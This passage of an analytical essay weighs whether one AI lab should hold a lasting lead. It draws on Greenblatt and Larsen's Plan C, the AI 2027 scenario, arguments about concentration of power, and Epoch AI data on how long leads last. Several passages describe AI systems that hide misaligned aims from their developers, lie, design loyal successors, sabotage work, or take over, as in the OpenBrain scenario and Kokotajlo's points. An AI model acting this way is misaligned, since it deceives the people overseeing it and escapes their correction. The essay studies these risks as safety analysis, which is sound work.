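Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different parameter values. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, and in 96% of those the technology gap was self-reinforcing. These shares depend heavily on the values he allowed and are not forecasts. He let the technology gap's own rate of change vary from shrinking at 0.30 a year to growing at 0.50, so the gap was self-reinforcing from the start in more than 60% of that range. He also assumed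 that AGI could replace human labour perfectly and that its owners could deploy it reliably.

When Sytsma extended the head start from three months to two years, extreme gaps became more common, but the follower still caught up in about a fifth of the runs. This happened because the feedback alone determines whether a gap eventually closes in his equations. If he is right, a three-month lead could last while a two-year lead disappeared.

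He also let the follower restrict the leader's access to hardware and slow its research once the leader was five times as rich. He tried this on the runs that would otherwise have ended in a 100-fold gap. Strong measures prevented that gap in 93% of the runs where the technology gap wasn't self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of those where it was.

### If the leader refuses to sell

One reply to Whitfill is that the leader can refuse to sell its model. Rivals would then have to rely on public research, their own discoveries and whatever they could steal.

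Sytsma built his model for whole economies, but it also suggests what a company would lose by refusing to take customers. A lab without customers learns nothing from wider use and earns nothing to spend on chips. It can still extend its lead if its models improve their successors fast enough and somebody else pays for the computing power. If the models improve their successors too slowly, rivals will catch up anyway, and the lab will have given up its income.

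The lab could also sell a service while keeping its methods secret, as Google sells advertising alongside its search results without revealing how its search engine works. It could go further and sell only what its best model produces, such as new drugs or finished software. A rival can't use a drug to design its next model. But the lab would then have to build or buy a business in every industry it wanted to earn money from, and wait years for its drugs to pass clinical trials. Customers who wanted a general-purpose model would go to its competitors, and their money would pay for the competitors' chips.

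## The view that a careful lab should get ahead and spend its lead on safety

Some safety researchers and some people who run labs want a careful developer to get ahead and spend its lead on safety work, because a lab in second place can't do much for safety by pausing. If that lab pauses for three months to find out whether it can trust its newest model, the leader carries on and the most powerful AI arrives just as soon. If the leader pauses instead, nobody has anything more powerful until a rival catches up.

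Proponents of this view would spend the lead mostly on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend. They worry that a lab could build an AGI with different aims and not notice, because the AI would have reason to behave well until it no longer needed to. If checking for this took a month, a lab with a rival two weeks behind might use the AI before the checks were finished.

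A lead of a few months would be enough to try this plan, so it doesn't need the kind of lead that Bostrom wrote about. But a lab whose rivals could match it immediately would have no lead to spend on safety.

In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four ways to reduce the danger, alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. He warned that the idea was highly controversial and that many of his readers, who already worried about AI, assumed it would do more harm than good.

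Anthropic is the obvious example. Its founders' decision to compete with OpenAI makes most sense if they thought a careful lab could do some good as one of the leading developers. Its policy on pausing follows similar logic. From February 2026, the company no longer promised to pause in cases where it lacked a significant lead. When Amodei called for a slower pace that September, he wanted rivals to slow down too.

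### Four plans, from ten years to almost nothing

How much time a lab could spend on safety depends on who else is willing to help. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sorts the possibilities by how much political will exists.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
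| B | The US government, which secures a lead for its own side | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little computing power | Almost none |

He adds a Plan E for a world where hardly anyone makes an effort and the most useful thing to do is build political will. His estimates of the risk that AI takes over run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgements, and extra time can't explain the whole difference between them, because a world that could agree on Plan A would probably also have more careful companies and better-informed governments.

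Plan C is the one that depends on a careful lab being ahead. At most, it provides less than a tenth as much time as Plan A. Greenblatt still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the outcome depends heavily on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

### What the leader would do

Greenblatt later worked out Plan C in more detail with Thomas Larsen. They wrote *AI 2040* with four other named authors. It is a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In a supplementary alignment roadmap, which they describe as a very rough draft, Greenblatt and Larsen also consider what a company should do if governments don't secure that time for it.

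They assume that a relatively responsible company is ahead and that its competitors would overtake it within 1 to 12 months if it stopped. Its leaders would accept a very damaging delay of several months to reduce the risk of AI takeover. But the leaders would still lean towards proceeding, and would run a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

The company would normally keep improving its models until they could automate both AI research and the continuing work of making AI safe, and then pause. Each month of the pause would then produce more safety research than if it had paused earlier, because its models could help more. Greenblatt and Larsen expect further gains in capability to help less, because people would still have to understand the research before relying on it.

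A company with an unusually long lead could also pause earlier and still stay ahead. If the leading country's labs slowed down together at an early stage, they could lose almost none of their lead over foreign rivals who were advancing mainly by stealing from them, because there would be less to steal. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo makes a similar point about China, whose progress he thinks depends largely on American progress.

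Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company set the length of the pause by comparing what another month of safety work would achieve with the risk of losing the lead. The company would pause for longer if it found signs that its models were deceiving it, and would have to cut the pause short if it learned that a rival was closer than it had thought.

The company would spend most of its lead on the pause but should keep some in reserve. After the pause, it would hand over to its AI systems, which would do nearly all the work of designing their successors and would make the strategic decisions. The AI systems would still have to make sure each new generation was safe, which takes time that a reckless rival wouldn't spend. If the rival had already caught up, they would have to neglect safety or fall behind.

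What the company can do about its rivals also depends on how much its safety method slows development. If the delay is small, the company can give the method away, because competitors lose little by using it. But competitors in a hurry will probably ignore a method that slows them down a lot. The company could try to outrace them, although its safety method would make it slower than rivals that didn't use one. It could also ask governments to bar competitors from building such systems, or to make everyone use the method. Greenblatt and Larsen also consider stopping rivals by force or sabotage, which many people fear a leading lab would do.

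The company could also stop for good and let its rivals overtake it. It could then put everything into safety research and offer the results to whoever was in front. Governments might take its warnings more seriously if it had given up its position to make them. The winner might not use the research properly, but Greenblatt and Larsen point out that this is a convenient thing for the leader to believe. They doubt that a chief executive would agree to drop out, though they think people might look back on it as clearly the right thing to do.

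Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, gave similar advice in 2025 to an imaginary careful developer called Magma. He advised Magma to scale up aggressively until AI was speeding up its research significantly. Until then, Magma would put most of its safety effort into preparation, such as tightening its security and warning others about the risks. Clymer describes three ways this could end acceptably. AI systems could safely replace Magma's human researchers, developers could agree on a long pause, or Magma could give up its place in the race. A lab that followed this advice would look much like a careless one from the outside until quite late.

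Greenblatt and Larsen consider AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, because a company with so little time couldn't achieve a high degree of safety. They also expect real companies to act much less reasonably than the plan proposes. A company would probably go past the point where it should have paused, while insisting that people stay in charge. People would then become too slow to follow what was happening, and the AI would be running the project without anyone having decided that it should.

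### Spending a six-month lead

Suppose lab A builds a model that can automate research on 1 January, and lab B will build an equally good one on 1 July. Lab A pauses for four months and restarts on 1 May, with two months of its lead left.

The value of those four months depends on how much the model speeds up safety research. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt calculates that speed-up by raising the speed-up in AI research to the power of 0.6. Larsen, who says he is very unsure, gives an 80% chance that AI research would be moving between 5 and 100 times as fast at the point where the lab should pause. Safety research would then be about 2.6 to 16 times as fast, so a four-month pause would yield between ten months and a little over five years of safety research at the old pace. The top of that range is probably too high, because Greenblatt expects safety research to lag further behind as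 the models improve.

Now suppose lab A's safety measures make it 20% slower than lab B from then on. In May and June, lab A makes 1.6 months of progress. From July, lab B gains 0.2 months on lab A each month, so it catches up after eight months, at the start of the following March. Lab A has until then to persuade its rivals to use its safety method or get a government to act. If lab A had paused for the full six months, lab B would have pulled ahead as soon as lab A restarted.

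In practice, lab A wouldn't know that its lead was six months, because it couldn't test the models lab B was using internally. If the real lead was four months, lab A would have no reserve left when it restarted. The same would happen if lab B heard about the pause and worked 50% faster. A lab that overestimated its rivals would rush when it had time to spare.

These figures are also for the middle of the range that Greenblatt and Larsen consider. With a one-month lead, lab A could pause for only about 20 days and keep 10 in reserve.

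### The choice in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and others published in 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that has to choose whether to spend its lead on safety. OpenBrain is two months ahead of a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest AI makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. The safety team finds signs that this AI is working against the company, and asks to go back to an older model until the team knows more.

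The evidence is circumstantial, and the company's leaders worry that a pause would hand the lead to China. A committee of company and government officials decides by a vote of 6–4. In one ending the majority votes to carry on, and in another it votes to slow down.

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone.

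If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who establish that the AI has been lying. The company shuts it down and trains a less capable model that is easier to understand. By December, DeepCent has caught up.

OpenBrain recovers because the US government steps in. The president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading American competitors and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By January 2028, it has an AI it can trust that is roughly as capable as the dangerous one was in October. In this ending, the two-month lead gives OpenBrain time to prove that something is wrong, but it needs its competitors' chips to stay in the race while it fixes the problem.

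The authors think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't recommend the rest of that ending as a plan. It depends on some good luck. In it, the researchers find proof quickly, and the other American companies cooperate in return for a share of control, even though their leaders rate OpenBrain's safety record much lower than OpenBrain does.

### Every lab can think itself the careful one

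Those fictional chief executives have real counterparts. OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind with AGI, and Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI. Each time, people worried about the race responded by joining it. If five labs each believe they are the most careful, all five have a reason to race, and at least four of them are wrong. The belief is also convenient for people who stand to become rich and famous if their lab wins.

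A defender of Plan C can answer that it is mainly advice for a lab that is already ahead. Someone could wish nobody had entered the race and still want the leader to spend its lead on safety. I think this reply is right, but it doesn't justify starting another lab or trying to overtake the current leader.

A lab could also make it easier for others to judge how careful it is by announcing in advance what would make it pause and for how long, and by letting outsiders check whether the conditions for pausing had been met. But Greenblatt and Larsen want the length of the pause to depend on how close the rivals are, and the lab itself would often judge that. A fixed promise would be easier to check, but it might force the lab to keep pausing after it had lost its lead.

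### Getting ahead could use up more time than it gains

To get ahead, a careful lab has to raise money, build data centres and release better models, which can push its rivals to go faster. If it funds its lead by selling its models, it also gives followers some of the help that Whitfill described.

Suppose the extra competition brings AGI forward by a year and gives the careful lab a six-month lead, four months of which it spends on a pause. The world has lost twelve months of safety research at the present pace. At the low end of Larsen's range, the pause makes up for only about ten of those months, so the lab would have done better to stay out of the race. At the high end, the pause is worth more than five years of research at that pace, and joining looks well worth it. The argument therefore depends heavily on how useful AI will be for safety research and on how much one more competitor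 speeds up AGI's arrival.

This comparison covers only researchers. Legislatures and courts would also lose a year of preparation, and a four-month pause inside one company would give them little of that time back.

Supporters of a careful lab would say that AGI is coming anyway, so staying out mostly changes who builds it. They can also argue that a year of delay now would be worth less than it seems. Kokotajlo points out that the world keeps adding computing power while development is paused, so if an agreement to slow down collapsed, the race would resume at a faster pace. This could also apply to an early slowdown by a single lab, though much less strongly, since its rivals would be using the new chips all along.

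### A few months may be too short

Even a lab that spent its whole lead on safety might not solve the problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that a few months would probably not be enough, and gives several reasons:

- An AI that knows it has the wrong aims might hide them, so researchers can't simply test for the problem, fix it and test again.
- A lab would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and might have to start some training runs again with a different design.
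- Safety measures take time and computing power themselves, much as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car.

"Most things take more than three months," he adds. He expects alignment to take more than a year, and he isn't sure that even a decade would be enough if people did the research without AI. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could do it in a few years. That is still longer than any lead in Plan C. It is also hard to reconcile with the happier ending of the scenario he co-wrote in 2025, where OpenBrain gets from the vote to a trustworthy AI in about three months.

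Greenblatt and Larsen would agree that a few months can't guarantee safety. They think the time is worth having because it could lower the risk, and a company in danger of being overtaken can only use the time it has. Researchers might use a pause to fix the faults they can find and still miss a well-hidden one. The pause's success would depend on how many of the dangerous faults are well hidden, which nobody knows.

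The company could also use its lead to gain more time with governments' help. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that it show governments what its models can do and how they could go wrong, and use the models to develop ways of checking whether countries are keeping an agreement. If this persuaded the US government to act, the company could have the one to three years described in Plan B instead of a few months. But it might have to prove in public that its best model was dangerous, just when its investors were expecting that model to start paying them back.

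## The view that no single lab should hold such a lead

Some people don't want any lab to have a secure lead, even a lab that means well and plans to use its lead for safety. They think such a lead would be dangerous whoever held it, partly because it could outlast the lab's good intentions. A chief executive can change her mind, or she can retire or be forced out by the board, and the models would work just as well for her successor.

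Alignment research, which would take up most of a careful lab's lead, also covers only part of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways in which AGI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AI with the wrong aims takes over.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
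- A country goes to war to stop another from getting AGI.
- Rapid change causes one disruption after another until society breaks down.
- Competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI, until they no longer control what happens.

Solving alignment would by itself remove only the first of these. In the second, the AI does exactly what its owner wants, so better alignment could even make that outcome easier to achieve.

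### Power without the usual checks

Powerful people need others to carry out their decisions. A president needs officials and soldiers, and a chief executive needs engineers, suppliers and customers. Any of them can refuse, leave or talk to a journalist. If AI could do their work, their refusal would matter much less. If only a small group had the strongest AI, nobody else would have comparable AI to resist them with. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, warned that a small group could use AI to seize power.

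In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo describes an extreme case. If AIs ran almost the whole economy and the armed forces, whoever controlled the AIs would control everything. Most people could lose influence without anyone deliberately taking it, because a government that no longer needed their work would have less reason to care what they wanted.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument against a US government project to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner and others want such a project as protection against authoritarian states, but Katzke and Futerman reply that an AI able to overpower foreign armies would also give the people in charge of it unprecedented power at home. A race would make this worse, they argue, because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, leaving the public no say in it.

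A company has fewer internal checks than a democratic government. The public doesn't elect its leaders, and one person may hold most of the shareholder votes. But it has to obey the courts, police and tax collectors of the country where it operates. People who hold this view worry that exclusive access to the best AI would weaken those outside checks. Suppose a regulator wanted to investigate the lab, and only the lab's own model was good enough to go through the evidence. The regulator could use that model or do without, and the lab would have the advantage either way.

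The argument is about the power a lab would have if its lead were large and lasting and its AI were in use across the economy or government. A lab three months ahead in research wouldn't have that power. People who want to prevent a large, lasting lead would still act early, because a small one could grow quickly during takeoff.

### Why others would rush, spy or attack

If rivals believe the winner will control the future, they have strong reasons to stop anyone else from winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mainly about states, especially the United States and China. A state that feared losing could cut back on safety to go faster. It could also steal the leader's model, sabotage its training runs or, in the worst case, fire missiles at its data centres.

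In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that a state would go that far. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But the danger would grow if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both countries could go into a crisis expecting to win.

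The leader could feel the same pressure. Kokotajlo points out that a country with all the leading companies might be able to destroy its competitors, and would have a pressing reason to, since those competitors would otherwise eventually catch up. A lead that its holder expects to lose could therefore be more dangerous than a permanent one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the choice by scoring each outcome. The first column shows the scores they think supporters of racing would give, and the second shows the scores adjusted for their own arguments.

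| Outcome for one side | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs in the first column form a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). In the second column, a side does best to hold back if its rival holds back (5 against 3) and to race if its rival races (1 against 0), so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If the rival is visibly trying to secure an unbeatable lead, the side has good reason to expect it to race.

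Only the order of the scores matters, and the authors judged what that order should be. They lowered the score for a race between both sides because of the risks, and the score for racing alone because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage might require AI many steps better than a competitor's, which would be hard to achieve if the competitor could steal each step. They raised the score for both sides holding back because cooperation could reduce the risks for everyone.

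### Which of these arguments apply to companies

The argument about rushing applies to labs as well as states, because a lab that thinks its competitor is about to win has the same reason to shorten its tests and keep its methods secret.

The argument about theft applies even more strongly to a single private lab. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would protect them from a determined attempt at theft by a powerful state. A private lab that got far ahead would have to defend itself against foreign intelligence services.

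The argument about war applies only indirectly, because labs can't wage war on each other. But a foreign government might attack an American lab's data centres if it expected the US government to use the lab's models against it. The lab would then have created a risk of war that it had no army or diplomats to manage.

Of these claims, the one that winning is worth less than it seems applies least well to companies. A state that gave up hope of dominating its rivals might see little point in racing, but a company could still win its rivals' customers. If a lab valued winning alone at 6 rather than 3, the second column would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence and think the talk of a race comes largely from the United States, but it would be harder to argue that the American companies aren't racing each other.

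### Mistakes that nobody outside could catch

When two labs have similar models and one finds a fault, the other can check whether its own model has it. If a single lab is far ahead, nobody else has a comparable system to experiment on. Even honest and careful staff at that lab might share a mistaken assumption that a competitor would have noticed.

Outsiders already find it hard to check what labs are doing. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes the problem in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written after months of preparing a public report on the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. METR had to justify in advance every piece of information it wanted to publish. It could ask about specific worries, but not for a detailed description of how a company trained its models. The companies could also remove whatever they wanted from the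 report, so for months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part voluntarily. A lab that had stopped selling its models and no longer needed anyone's goodwill could refuse to answer.

Outsiders also could not make the lab keep its promise to use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the leader will still want to do so when the time comes, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. The same doubt applies to a company whose leaders come to think that their model is probably safe enough.

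A lab might also be mistaken about values. Its AI could work exactly as intended and give everyone a comfortable life, but follow values that later generations would reject. If nobody could challenge the lab by then, people might never be able to correct the mistake.

### Wide access and open research

One remedy is to give as many people as possible access to the strongest AI. Kokotajlo thinks the world would be much better off if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. They are now doing the reverse, which could leave a large gap between what the companies have and what the public can use or understand.

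Selling access would narrow the gap, but the lab could cut off any customer it disliked. Publishing the model's weights would give people access the lab couldn't revoke. CFG, a European think tank, says that open-weight models prevent power from becoming concentrated but need strong defences against misuse. A criminal could download the model too, and the lab couldn't withdraw it after discovering a dangerous fault.

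Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose total research transparency, because access to a finished model doesn't reveal how the lab made it. As a first approximation, anyone could see whatever a lab's researchers can see, including training code and experimental results, and run any experiment they can run. The weights and customers' data would stay private.

The METR employee gives several reasons to want this. Scientists wouldn't have to guess in advance which facts would matter, and could discuss them with anyone from the first day. Safety rules would be much easier to enforce, because people could look at what a company was doing, and its competitors' researchers would be well placed to spot a violation. A company would also find it much harder to secretly train a model to favour its owners. Kokotajlo compares this to a food's ingredients list, which doesn't guarantee that the food is healthy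 but means buyers needn't rely on the manufacturer's word.

Transparency would also shrink the lead, since every rival could copy the leader's methods. People who hold this view see that as a benefit, but it is the main drawback for the companies, because it would wipe out most of the value of their intellectual property. Governments would have to force them to accept transparency. The United States would also give up a large part of its lead over China. The METR employee supports the idea but expects the world to settle for outside auditors instead. Kokotajlo would be very happy with auditors who could verify the answers they were given, though the public would have to trust the auditors to be competent and to resist pressure from companies and governments.

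Openness could also be dangerous. In the online discussion of the proposal by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, one reader argued that researchers would probably find and publish a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. He preferred to restrict what they could tell each other. One of the proposal's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if there were enough political support. Having to share every discovery should make research less attractive to companies, but another commenter thought this effect was overstated because a company would still gain from being first. A third said that co-author Romeo Dean has accepted that the slowdown in research would have to come more from regulation than from transparency.

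### A slow, open regime run by two countries

The most detailed version of such regulation is Plan A, the agreement between the United States and China in *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* how the two countries could make a deal without trusting each other:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make these, and all of them are in the two countries or in places that depend on them.
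2. They use customer records and the enormous power consumption of data centres to find existing chips.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing.

The planners estimate that this would cover 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage with them. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose before then, and before better chips and methods make dangerous AI too easy to build in secret.

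Existing companies would keep training and selling models, but below a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work on alignment. Kokotajlo expects other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders, because nobody could let AI rapidly improve itself in the meantime and everyone could read everyone else's research.

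Either country might still be tempted to wait until it had more chips and then break the agreement. To prevent this, the two countries would arrange for the chips built under the agreement to be disabled or destroyed if it collapsed, which would leave a country that broke it roughly where it started. Each country could hold a switch that disabled the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone.

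China has a clear reason to accept the deal, because it is behind and the deal would keep the two countries level. It is harder to see why the United States would give up its lead, unless its government had become frightened of what its own companies were building. The proposal's own estimate is a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens, and about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

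A critic in the same discussion doubts that officials could keep up. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its model slightly smarter. By the time an American agency with 200 staff raises this with India, several other companies have copied the technique, and the president is busy with something else. He thinks such a regime could slow progress in AI methods by a factor of two at most. He would rather dismantle the factories that make the chips, because officials can easily check whether a factory is still standing. One author replied that dismantling them might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project would then gain more because everyone else would have stopped.

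### Several labs could mean several chances of catastrophe

Spreading the strongest AI among more labs creates more places where something can go wrong. Suppose one lab has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If five labs each had that chance independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%. Five labs would be as safe as one only if outside scrutiny cut each lab's risk to about 1%.

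Real labs use similar methods and would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the total would be lower than 23%. But they also differ in how careful they are. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. If four labs decide a model is too dangerous to build and the fifth disagrees, the fifth will build it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to compete with the largest labs today, but more might if the largest labs published everything.

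Competition also makes the last of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's five catastrophes more likely. A company that insisted on human approval for every important decision would lose business to one that let its AI decide. A lab with no close rival would not face that pressure and could keep people in charge.

Defenders of Plan A can answer that they want several labs under a common limit, which would bind the least careful lab as well as the others. Under their plan, AIs from different companies and countries would also watch each other for signs of sabotage, which works best if they are about equally capable. Having several labs also gives more chances of solving alignment. Rendall and colleagues expect a state that solved it to share the answer, because it wouldn't want its rivals to lose control of their AI either. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information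 about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

This reply works for Plan A but not for wide access alone. Without a common limit, publishing the strongest models would spread power more evenly, but it would also let the least careful developer set everyone's pace.

### Power could move to states instead

A regime strong enough to hold back every lab would give a lot of power to the governments running it. Under Plan A, the United States and China would control the chips, inspect the data centres and set the limit on capability. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. People who object to one company making decisions for everyone may object almost as much to two governments doing so.

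Kokotajlo acknowledges this problem. If the government alone could see inside a lab, he says, a president might secretly order the lab to make its AIs loyal to him. This is one reason he wants the public to see the research too. The plan also has no world regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched. Citizens would receive regular payments from the profits of AI, so they would keep some economic power after losing their jobs. They could also consult honest AI advisers, which might make them harder to mislead at elections.

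Kokotajlo told an interviewer that full transparency wouldn't be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, because people might see exactly what was happening and still be unable to prevent it. Transparency also wouldn't cover anything a government managed to hide. One participant in the online discussion, who questioned restricting publication, expected that the US and Chinese governments could build secret projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders had. Open research would narrow the gap in knowledge but not in computing power.

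Alexander describes a more radical safeguard for around 2040. Once people were very sure that AIs were aligned, they would give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected and other leaders kept control of ordinary policy. An AI could then refuse to help with a coup. But someone would first have to decide which orders the AI should refuse, and under Plan A the US and Chinese governments would have the most influence over that decision.

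## How long leads last, and whether automated research lengthens them

The four views differ partly on how far apart the leading labs are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes some of the most useful measurements. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into a single score.

One benchmark can't track a lead for long, because models soon get almost everything right. Epoch therefore combines benchmarks, fitting an S-shaped curve to each one to predict how a model of any given ability would score. Some benchmarks separate weak models and others separate strong ones, so together they cover a wider range of ability than any single benchmark could. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

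### How long first place lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead after GPT-4 and by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of those 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

Companies hold the lead for longer than individual models do, because the next top model often comes from the same company. By Epoch AI's dates and scores, OpenAI had the top model on all but about 40 of the 635 days from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026. Google took first place twice, for 16 days and 23 days.

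But a company can be first without being far ahead. The same list gives a rough idea of how long OpenAI's leads lasted. For each OpenAI model that raised the record by at least two points in that period, the table shows how long another company took to release a model that scored as high.

| OpenAI model | Released | Score | First rival to match it | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
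| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1.5 |

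The median is about three and a half months, twice as long as the typical model stays on top. That is within the two to nine months that Greenblatt's Plan C would spend on safety, but well short of the year that Kokotajlo considered normal, which only GPT-4 came close to.

Very small differences in score can change these figures a lot. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after less than three months, so a slightly looser definition of a match would cut OpenAI's longest lead in the table by more than half. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 159 to 165, and an earlier edition of the index had it narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5.

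The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 2-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart, so neither had a clear lead on this measure. Moonshot AI was third, about 5 points behind the leader, or a little over four months. The best models from Google, Meta and xAI were around 8 points behind, or about seven months.

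Open-weight models matter here because a follower can download them and build on them. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch's October 2025 study. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The four-month and seven-month figures can both be right, because the top score rises in jumps and rose unusually fast around then, by more than 8 points in the five months to late April. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

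### What released models leave out

Nearly all of these figures describe released models, and a lab may have a better one that it hasn't released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until the following April. Google took first place at the end of March, but o3 scored about two and a half points higher than Google's model when it came out. It is quite possible that OpenAI never lost the lead, although the December version of o3 may have been weaker than the released one, and Google may also have had a stronger unreleased model.

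The index may have understated Anthropic's position in the spring of 2026. By April, the company was testing Claude Mythos Preview on research decisions, but Epoch's table has no index score for it. Until late May, Anthropic's best score was Claude Opus 4.7's, which was nearly 6 points below OpenAI's best.

Delays before release distort a comparison of release dates only if one lab waits longer than another. If every lab used its models privately for three months before releasing them, the gaps between releases would equal the real gaps. If the leader waited six months and the runner-up waited one, the real lead would be five months longer than the public one. Outsiders rarely know how long either lab has waited.

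Benchmarks can also hide a lead when models approach full marks. If each extra point on the index multiplies a model's odds of answering a question correctly by about 1.65, a four-point gain would raise a score of 50% to 88%, but a score of 95% only to about 99%. A few faulty questions could hide the second gain completely.

Benchmarks can quickly become too easy to distinguish the leading models. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. A rival model that could manage 40 hours might have got much the same result. Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests to its collection. One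 of them, MirrorCode, gives models weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, and the best score by July 2026 was 56%, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### How much of the research AI does

Outsiders rely mainly on labs' own reports to learn how much a model speeds up research inside the lab that made it. Even a perfect benchmark wouldn't show this.

According to Anthropic, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, the whole would have gone only about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise what Claude does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become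 the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

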